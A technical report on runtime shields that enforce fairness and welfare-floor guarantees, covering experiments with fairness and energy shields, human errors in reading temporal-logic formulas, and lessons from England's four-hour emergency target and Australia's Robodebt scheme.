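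No shielded run failed, but the paper proves that none could, so the loss of accuracy is more informative. At a threshold of 0.1, shields for demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9 per cent for every dataset and classifier. Shields for equal opportunity reduced it much more on some data. For German credit applicants grouped by gender, the loss was between 52 and 54 per cent, and even at a threshold of 0.2 it was about 25 per cent. These losses are probably larger because the shield must decide before anyone knows the applicant's true label, so it has to allow for both possibilities. In the median shielded run, the bias for equal opportunity was only about a fifth of the threshold.

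A fairness shield for a fixed horizon always exists, because accepting everyone or rejecting everyone gives both groups the same acceptance rate. A welfare office usually cannot afford to accept everyone, and rejecting everyone leaves them all without support. The experiments did not limit the number of acceptances, so they did not test cases where there are too few places to keep a guaranteed welfare floor.

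### When fair periods add up to an unfair record

An office may have to meet the threshold again and again, for instance at the end of every year, on its whole record since the start. The simplest method is to reuse the same shield in each period. This can fail even though every period is fair on its own. The following figures come from a family of counterexamples in the paper, with 100 applicants in each period and a threshold of 0.1:

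| | Group a accepted | Group b accepted | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0.09 |
| Second period | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |
| Both periods | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 |

Most members of group a applied when the office accepted almost everyone, and most members of group b applied when it accepted almost nobody. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Reusing the shield is guaranteed to work if the two groups have the same number of applicants in every period, which never happened in the experiments.

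The bounded-welfare variant prevents the problem by separately restricting each group's acceptance rate, which is all "welfare" means here. In every period, the shield keeps both groups' rates within the same interval [*l*, *u*], whose width is at most the threshold. A group's rate over several periods is a weighted average of its per-period rates, so it stays within the interval too. The two groups' rates over those periods therefore cannot differ by more than the threshold.

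This variant needs enough applicants from each group, because a small group can have only a few possible rates. With two applicants, the rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, and none of these lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The proof therefore assumes that each group has at least 1/(*u* − *l*) applicants per period, rounded up, which is five for the interval from 0.2 to 0.4. The shield can then accept one of the first five applicants, two of the first six and three of the first eleven, always the smallest number that keeps the rate at 0.2 or above.

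If a group has too few applicants in a period, the requirement lapses for that period, so small minorities are the most likely to lose the protection. In the income dataset, the smaller racial group makes up 9.8 per cent of the records. With 50 applicants per period and an interval of width 0.1, the group needs ten applicants, and the chance of getting that many is about 2 per cent.

A third version, the dynamic shield, recomputes the shield at the start of each period using the whole record. Its guarantee is also conditional. In effect, both groups must be large enough that a single decision cannot move their rates very far. The table shows how the three versions performed over ten periods of 50 applicants.

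| Shield | Measure of bias | Runs that met the proof's condition | Runs that were fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield reused | demographic parity | 0% | 95.7% |
| Bounded welfare | demographic parity | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| Dynamic | demographic parity | 100% | 100% |
| Same shield reused | equal opportunity | 0% | 100% |
| Bounded welfare | equal opportunity | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | equal opportunity | 49.8% | 100% |

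The bounded-welfare shield failed most often, although its guarantee is stricter than the threshold requires. It stopped intervening when its condition failed, whereas the reused shield continued. For demographic parity, the bounded-welfare shield also reduced accuracy the most on most of the data. At a threshold of 0.1, it reduced accuracy by 6 to 12 per cent, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 per cent for the dynamic shield.

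The lower bound *l* is a kind of floor, but it protects the group rather than each member. A designer could try to fix this by treating each household as its own group. With twelve monthly decisions per period and *l* set to one third, each household would receive support in at least four months of every year. But a household supported in the first four months of one year and the last four of the next would still go sixteen months without support. The number of counters would also grow with the number of households, so the algorithm would soon become impractical.

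### Energy shields

The fairness shields above follow the classifier until the threshold is at risk and then overrule it outright. *Energy Shields for Fairness* replaces this fixed rule with random interventions that become more likely as the record becomes more unfair.

The basic version handles a single stream of yes-or-no decisions. For household C, each decision could be whether C receives support that month, and the running average would be the share of months so far in which C received it. The designer chooses a pivot and an energy function, which is zero at the pivot and grows with distance from it. If C's share is below the pivot, the shield keeps every decision to support C and reverses each refusal with a probability equal to the energy. If the share is above the pivot, the shield keeps every refusal and reverses each decision to support C with a probability equal to the energy.

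One energy function in the experiments is 4(*m* − 0.5)², where *m* is the running average and 0.5 is the pivot. The shield reverses a refusal with probability 0.04 if C's share is 0.4, 0.16 if it is 0.3, and 0.64 if it is 0.1.

The average settles between the pivot and the rate the program would produce on its own. If the program alone would support C in 30 per cent of months, her share converges to about 36 per cent with this energy function, because the shield intervenes less as she approaches 50 per cent. To bring her to 50 per cent, the designer has to place the pivot higher and choose a function whose value at 0.5 is 2/7. The shield then changes 20 per cent of all decisions in the long run, which is the difference between 30 and 50 per cent.

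The specification has two parts. The running target is a safety property that requires the average to stay within an interval at every step after an initial period. The limit target is a liveness property that requires the average to converge to a value in a narrower interval.

If the program's own rate changes over time and nobody knows it, the shield cannot guarantee that C's long-run share will converge to a chosen value. With the energy function above, though, her share stays between 25 and 75 per cent in the long run whatever the program does. Even if the program always refused her, the shield would eventually bring her share to one month in four. This assumes that the shield can always grant support, so here too there is no budget limit.

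In one simulation, the running target was 0.4 to 0.6, the limit target was 0.49 to 0.51, and the program's own rate was 0.3. The paper compared the energy shield with a periodic fairness shield and with a naive shield that intervenes only when the next decision would leave the interval. When set to the running target, the periodic and naive shields kept the average near the edge of the interval and never brought it to the limit target. When set to the limit target, they intervened much more than the energy shield.

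The paper also compared the shields on three of the standard datasets, using the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The figures are averages over 18 combinations of dataset, group and training method, after 500 applicants.

| Shield | Final difference in rates | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Same shield reused | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

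The energy shield left the smallest difference, but it had the strictest target. Its running target allowed a difference of 0.15 and its limit target only 0.075, whereas the older shields had a single threshold of 0.15. The dynamic shield met that threshold in all 18 combinations and changed about a quarter as many decisions. The comparison would be more useful if all the shields had been given the same target for the final difference. In one combination, German credit applicants grouped by gender with an ordinary classifier, the energy shield's final difference was 0.095, which is outside its limit target. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies only in the limit.

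### What "with high probability" means for one person's floor

Energy shields guarantee the running target with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability the designer chooses to tolerate. The older fairness shields guarantee fairness on every run when their conditions hold.

If an office ran a separate shield with a δ of 0.01 for each of 10,000 households, it should expect up to 100 of them to fall outside the target at some time. To be 99 per cent sure that none did, it could set δ to one in a million for each household, but the shields would then have to intervene more. The guarantee also gives no help to a household that does fall outside the target, because the office promised it only a low risk.

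The proved bounds are also weak over a human lifetime. Suppose the running target is 0.4 to 0.6 and the average settles at 0.5. After *t* steps, the paper's general bound on the probability of being outside the target is 2 × e^(−*t*/3200). With monthly decisions, this bound is greater than 1 for the first 185 years and reaches 5 per cent only after about 980 years. The real probability is far lower. Even without a shield, the share of heads in 120 tosses of a fair coin has only about a 2 per cent chance of falling outside that interval. The paper's algorithm therefore looks for a suitable shield by calculating the probabilities for early steps exactly and using the general bound only for the distant future. An office would need to do the same calculation for its own programme, because the general bound gives a claimant no useful information within a lifetime.

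For the limit target, the average almost surely enters a limit interval around its final value and eventually stays there, but according to the paper, there is no fixed date by which this is certain to have happened. A household therefore could not use the limit target to show that the office was late.

Neither target limits how long C waits, as with other rules about a running share. If she received support in 72 of the first 120 months, she could then go 60 months without any before her share fell below 0.4. A designer who wants both gentle correction and a limit on each wait could combine an energy shield with an ordinary shield for a k-step floor.

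### Liveness goals in simulated worlds

Researchers have so far tested shields based on strategy templates, which can enforce eventual goals, on robots and games. *Follow the STARs* measures how often such shields achieve their goals and how much reward the system loses as a result. The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the required actions become more likely while the system does not take them.

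In the first experiment, a robot moves around a square grid with 5 to 13 cells on each side. Its policy maximises average reward, which the robot collects in one region. The specification requires the robot to visit another region infinitely often. The experiment used 383 grids and ran the robot for 100,000 steps on each. The two regions were close together in about half of the grids and far apart in the rest.

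As γ rose, the robot visited the required region more often and its average reward fell further below the maximum. Both changes were steeper when the regions were far apart, because each visit then took more time away from collecting reward. A welfare office would face a similar trade-off if a remedy for one person took up staff time that would have produced more welfare elsewhere. The paper plots these averages only for grids where the reward stayed within a stated distance of the maximum, so the plots leave out grids where enforcement lowered the reward by more than that.

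The experiment compared the shielded robot with a policy that included some random exploration. On many of these grids, a policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen visits the required region infinitely often with probability one, so it satisfies the specification without a shield. But its visits were extremely rare, and adding more randomness could not make them much more frequent. The shielded robot visited far more often and earned a similar reward. An evaluation of a right to an eventual remedy should therefore report how long people wait as well as whether the formula holds.

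The second experiment tested how shield computation scales with model size. Two simulated cooks prepare soups, and the specification requires them to produce certain additional recipes infinitely often. The models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the shield for the largest took about an hour. Ten households under a three-month floor have about a million safe combinations of counters, which is within that range, so listing them individually would be feasible.

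The third experiment is the most useful for judging what happens when the model is wrong. A lunar lander has a policy that lands it safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. The real simulation has eight continuous variables. The shield's model has only a 60 × 60 grid of positions, and it assumes that each thruster command moves the lander exactly one cell. The proof of correctness therefore does not apply. The paper compared three versions from 200 random starts:

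| Version | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| Shield with the liveness goal | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was meant to stop the lander from leaving the area or landing anywhere except on the pad. It did not steer the lander towards the pad, and most runs did not end there. Adding the liveness goal almost tripled the success rate, to 87 per cent. This is good evidence that a rough model can be useful, although the result depends on a well-chosen γ. The shield would have guaranteed success if its model had been correct, but 26 of the 200 runs failed. An office with an equally rough model of how payments reach people should not tell them that their remedy is guaranteed.

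### Agents that follow norms

Neufeld and colleagues designed the Merchant game to compare two ways of making a learning program follow norms. The merchant collects resources under two sets of rules that imitate ethical norms. In one approach, an algorithm turns the norms into an LTL specification before the game starts, and the program learns a policy that complies with it. In the other, a normative supervisor checks compliance with the norms while the program acts.

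At each step, the supervisor passes the norms and the current state to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, which works out which actions comply. The supervisor blocks the others. If no action complies, it selects the "lesser evil" among the violations. This lets it handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which a single LTL specification does not capture. One drawback is the time the theorem prover takes at every step. The supervisor also blocks only immediate violations, and because the learned policy is separate from the reasoning about norms, the program does not learn to avoid situations in which every action breaks a rule.

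The difference would be large for a welfare floor. Suppose six households share two places a month under the two-month floor, and the program supports A and B in the first month and proposes them again in the second. The supervisor would allow this because C, D, E and F would have been below the floor for only two months. In the third month all four would need support, but the program could support only two of them. A shield computed from the LTL formula would have rejected the second-month proposal.

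After a breach, the supervisor has an advantage over the shield. If one month's budget does not arrive, some breach is unavoidable, and under the floor's formula one breach is then no better than four. A supervisor can still look for the option that violates the norms least. A sensible design might use the shield while the floor can be kept and switch to the supervisor when it can't, but the designer would still have to decide what makes one violation less bad than another.

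Giving a norm strict priority can make a learning program abandon its other aims. Suppose an office first maximises the probability of keeping the floor and considers everything else only to break ties. If every extra payment into a reserve fund halves the remaining risk of a breach, the risk never reaches zero, so the office would put all its spare money into the reserve even after the risk had become negligible. A shield does not have this problem, because it treats all decisions that keep the floor in its model the same. A designer who uses probabilities instead could set a target, such as a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the floor over ten years, and let the program pursue its other aims once it meets the target.

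### Following the same people over time

None of these experiments tracks how many months a person spends below a floor. The fairness experiments come closest to welfare decisions, but their datasets describe each person at a single time. A shield can calculate acceptance rates from such records but not how long anyone has gone without support. Simulating more applicants from the same datasets would not help, because no applicant would return with a history.

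A test of a k-step floor would need records of the same households over many months. Bossert and colleagues used European surveys that followed households over several years, but a yearly survey would miss a three-month spell below the floor. Administrative records of benefit payments might be detailed enough. The test would also need a fixed budget, since the most important result would be how much total welfare an office loses by keeping the floor for everyone.

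The fairness shields observe each decision immediately, but an office may learn about a failed payment weeks later. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends safety shields to delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and a driving simulator. Adding a similar delay to a welfare simulation would show how many places the office has to reserve for people whose situation it does not yet know.

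Even good records show only what happened under the old policy, so a simulation has to assume how a household's income would have changed if it had received support in different months. *Fairness Shields* avoids this question by assuming that decisions never affect who applies later. That is reasonable for testing an algorithm but wrong for welfare, where support in one month may keep a household out of debt in the next. A simulation that ignored this effect could overestimate the cost of a floor. It could also underestimate the cost if people applied more often once they knew about the guarantee. An office could measure both effects only by introducing the floor, perhaps in some districts before others.

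## Evidence from human readers and from institutions with deadlines

Before an office introduces a welfare floor, someone has to read the formula and confirm that it protects people as intended. Experiments have tested how well readers do this. A hospital target and a debt-recovery scheme offer less direct evidence about what happens once a rule is in force.

### Whether readers can tell what a formula permits

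In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw a series of starting positions, each with an STL specification, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

The average participant got 45 per cent right. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a specification did so could have expected to score 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For a welfare floor, wrongly approving a formula is the more dangerous error because it leaves someone unprotected.

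Participants received the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their mistakes.

The evidence on training is weak. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but participants were not randomly assigned to training, so other differences between them could explain the correlation. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

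*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested one teaching method with 55 adults and a similar game. Two groups had to draw routes before answering. To approve a specification, they drew three winning routes that satisfied it, and to reject it, they drew one losing route that satisfied it. A program told one of these groups whether its routes satisfied the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes. Accuracy was 66 per cent without feedback, 67 per cent with feedback and 62 per cent in the control group. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. These figures leave out eight participants who gave up, and real reviewers may give up too.

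Drawing examples may have misled some people. When a specification allowed a loss, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn routes that satisfied it. A few good examples don't show that a rule excludes every bad one. One participant had the better method of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would let it. A reviewer of a welfare floor could similarly imagine an allocator trying to give C as little as possible.

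Both experiments used an artificial game and mostly untrained people, so a benefits lawyer might do better with rules about benefits. But familiar words can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which trained computer scientists reasoned less logically about specifications that mentioned real-world things. A reader who sees a proposition called `remedyC` might assume that the remedy is adequate, though the formula does not require it to be.

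### The missing "always"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied the mistakes people make with LTL. They surveyed students on an applied logic course and researchers who had used LTL. The table shows the percentage of wrong translations in each direction.

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
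| English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and the most common error in writing was to leave out a G ("always"). One of the sentences to translate was "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row." If we replace the red light with `belowC`, this is the two-month floor from the household example:

```
Correct:    G ¬(belowC ∧ X belowC ∧ XX belowC)
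Without G:    ¬(belowC ∧ X belowC ∧ XX belowC)
```

The second formula covers only the first three months. Suppose a shield enforces it for each of the three households, and the office can support two of them a month. The allocator supports A and B for two months, and the shield makes it support C in the third. The formula is now true for all three households whatever happens later, so the allocator can support A and B forever, leaving C with one month's support in total. A three-month trial would not reveal this problem.

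The error also affects the right to a remedy. Without its G, `G(harmC → F remedyC)` becomes `harmC → F remedyC`, which guarantees a remedy only for a harm in the first month. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that uses a formula of this form as an example. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions, and 23 per cent of the answers were wrong. Misplaced assumptions about G were again the most common problem and made up 29 per cent of the errors. The tutor gives people more questions on whatever they find difficult, so these rates don't represent LTL users in general.

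People also misread U ("until"). In the study by Greenman and colleagues, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven 2022 students confused it with the weaker W ("unless") when they translated formulas into English. Someone who misread the due-process right, `¬evict U hearing`, this way would miss that it guarantees a hearing. A less common mistake was to think that the first condition must end when the second begins. On that reading, `¬cutC U heardC` would require the office to cut C's support as soon as it hears her case.

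The participants in these surveys had no tools to test a formula's meaning, and such tools would probably have caught some errors. But Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool cannot find a mistake if the formula and the system are wrong in the same way. For example, an allocator built to protect C for only three months would pass a check against the formula without G.

### Choosing between formulas by judging examples

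Language models can now draft the formulas, but someone still has to check what they produce. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called `pick` that lets people do this without reading LTL:

1. The user describes the rule in English, and a language model proposes several formulas.
2. The tool finds a trace that one formula allows and another forbids.
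3. The user says whether the rule should allow that trace.
4. The tool uses the answers to eliminate formulas, until one or none is left.

To separate the two versions of C's floor, the tool could show this trace, where an x marks a month below the floor:

```
Month   1  2  3  4  5  6
C       .  .  .  x  x  x
```

The correct formula forbids this trace, but the one without G allows it. A claimant can judge the trace without knowing what G means. Judging it draws her attention to a bad history that a formula might permit. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments often failed to find such histories themselves.

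In experiments, the tool worked significantly better than showing users the candidate formulas, and it helped them notice when no candidate was right. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, in which the median participant judged 8 traces to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine. These results are encouraging for simple rules, but the tool's questions can only cover differences between the candidates. If every candidate leaves out people who never registered with the office, no question will reveal the omission.

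*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) presents a method for translating English into STL that gives every temporal operator an explicit time interval. A promise with no time limit therefore appears as `F[0,∞)`, which would help a reader notice that a remedy has no deadline. Wickström (2025) argues in *Computer Says No* that testing tools should explain why a formula failed, since many report only "false", perhaps with a trace. An official answering a complaint about a breached welfare floor would need such an explanation.

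### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

From 2004, English hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target the government later lowered to 95 per cent. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that hospitals faced a financial penalty for missing the target, and that their managers risked losing their jobs.

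The target resembles the bounded response `G(arrive → F≤4h leave)` for each patient, but it does not guarantee that any particular patient will leave within four hours. A department with 300 patients a day could let 15 of them wait indefinitely and still meet the 95 per cent target.

Patients' departures bunched just before the four-hour limit. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used this pattern to estimate the target's effects. The general method is to fit a smooth curve to the waiting times further from the limit and treat it as what would have happened without a target. If the curve predicts 120 departures in the last ten minutes before the limit and the records show 300, then the target hurried the extra 180 patients. Comparing recorded treatment and deaths with a similar prediction gives the target's effect on each.

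Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Admission counts as leaving the department, so a doctor who is still undecided as the deadline approaches can meet the target by admitting the patient. Despite these distortions, mortality fell by an estimated 14 per cent.

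The estimate assumes that, without the target, waits and deaths would follow a smooth pattern around four hours. It also assumes that the target did not affect patients far from the deadline. If staff neglected those patients to hurry others, the method could miss the harm.

The reason mortality fell is less certain. Gruber and colleagues compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and concluded that shorter waits, rather than the extra treatment, saved the lives. According to a summary on VoxEU, the comparisons behind this explanation are not causal. If the extra admissions saved the lives, a deadline that only made departments faster would not have the same benefit.

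Critics called the four-hour target for emergency departments arbitrary and unrelated to patients' health. Black (2022) replied to them in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, when NHS England was planning to abolish the target. He cites a study of two years of complete English records, which found notably higher mortality among admitted patients who waited much longer than four hours. This finding is a good reason to prevent long waits, but it does not show that four hours is the best limit.

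The target also gives a hospital little reason to hurry once it has missed the target for a patient. Suppose one doctor is free, one patient has waited five hours and another has waited three hours and fifty minutes. The hospital's figures improve only if the doctor sees the second patient first. A welfare office judged only by a k-step floor would have the same incentive to neglect households whose floor it had already broken. A second, later deadline would give it a reason to help them.

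Bunching would probably occur under a shield too. In the example with six households and a three-month floor, the optimiser that picks the best allowed pair each month always leaves households C, D, E and F, which gain least from support, waiting the full three months. A designer who wants shorter waits has to set a shorter limit or change the optimiser's objective to favour earlier support.

Setting a deadline does not give an institution the capacity to meet it. In a debate reported by Medical Xpress (2017), doctors who defended the NHS waiting-time target said it had undoubtedly reduced waits, but that the NHS as a whole had not met it since 2015 because of rising demand and full hospitals.

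### Robodebt and errors in the measured proposition

Hospitals could usually measure a patient's waiting time directly, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits, relied on incomes it had not measured. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

By law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended on what she earned in that fortnight. The Robodebt scheme instead took her yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year, as Community Legal Centres Australia explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. If this average differed from the income she had reported for a fortnight, the system could automatically generate a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme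 found that the method produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed the data for the Commission, wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which was unlikely for students and many people without standard full-time jobs.

In this invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A student earns $1,300 in each of ten fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 16 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives $500 each time. She owes nothing, but the system averages her yearly earnings of $13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $300, so the system calculates an overpayment of $200 in each of the 16 fortnights and bills her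 for $3,200.

Suppose another person earned $500 in every fortnight, claimed benefits in the same 16 fortnights and falsely reported no earnings. He does owe $3,200. His yearly earnings and fortnightly reports are identical to the student's, so any program that uses only these records must give the same result for both people and will be wrong about at least one.

A shield would have the same problem. Suppose it enforces `G(recoverC → owesC)`, which forbids the office to recover money from C unless she owes it. If the office calculates `owesC` by averaging, the proposition evaluates to true for the student and the shield allows the recovery. She loses $3,200 even though the formula is correct and the shield enforces it. Robustness doesn't help either, because it measures the margin in the recorded figures, not how far those figures are from the truth.

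The same mistake could make a welfare floor fail, because an average doesn't show periods of low income. If an office promised to support anyone earning less than $400 a fortnight but used average earnings, the student would appear to earn $500 every fortnight. She would receive no support in the 16 fortnights when she earned nothing.

A shield designed for incomplete information could avoid the wrongful recovery by treating both histories as possible and waiting for more evidence. But its designer would first have to recognise that one yearly total is compatible with many patterns of fortnightly earnings. Robodebt assumed a single pattern, and a shield built on that assumption could not detect the error from its inputs.

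The necessary evidence was in payslips and bank statements outside the system, but Robodebt left recipients to find these and disprove their debts. In a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology". A better rule would be `G(recoverC → checkedC)`, where `checkedC` means someone has examined C's actual earnings for the fortnights in question. This rule would also protect people who never dispute a debt. It still depends on the check being genuine, so the office would also need outside audits.

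Some people recognised the problem while the scheme was running. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017, two years before it ended. A welfare office that uses a shield therefore needs a way for claimants and outside experts to challenge the data and get it corrected. Reviewing only the cases the shield flags would not be enough, because the shield would have flagged nothing here.

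### How far the cases apply to shields

People ran the emergency departments, and no shield enforced the four-hour target. Fear of dismissal and fines probably influenced managers, whereas a shield restricts decisions directly. Doctors also had aims that the target did not mention, and most would not send a dying patient home to meet it. A program whose objective omitted health might, because discharge and admission both make `leave` true. The 14 per cent fall in mortality is good evidence that a deadline can help when conscientious people carry it out, but it does not predict what a shielded program would achieve.

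Robodebt is closer to a machine-enforced rule because the system could generate debts automatically. But it had no temporal specification or shield, and it was meant to recover money, not to guarantee support. Its error was also easier to prevent than some measurement errors. Whiteford said the conflict with long-standing policy should have been obvious from the start, so comparing the calculation with the law before launch could have exposed it. If the office recorded a payment as sent but it never reached C's account, the error would be harder to find, because the calculation could be lawful.
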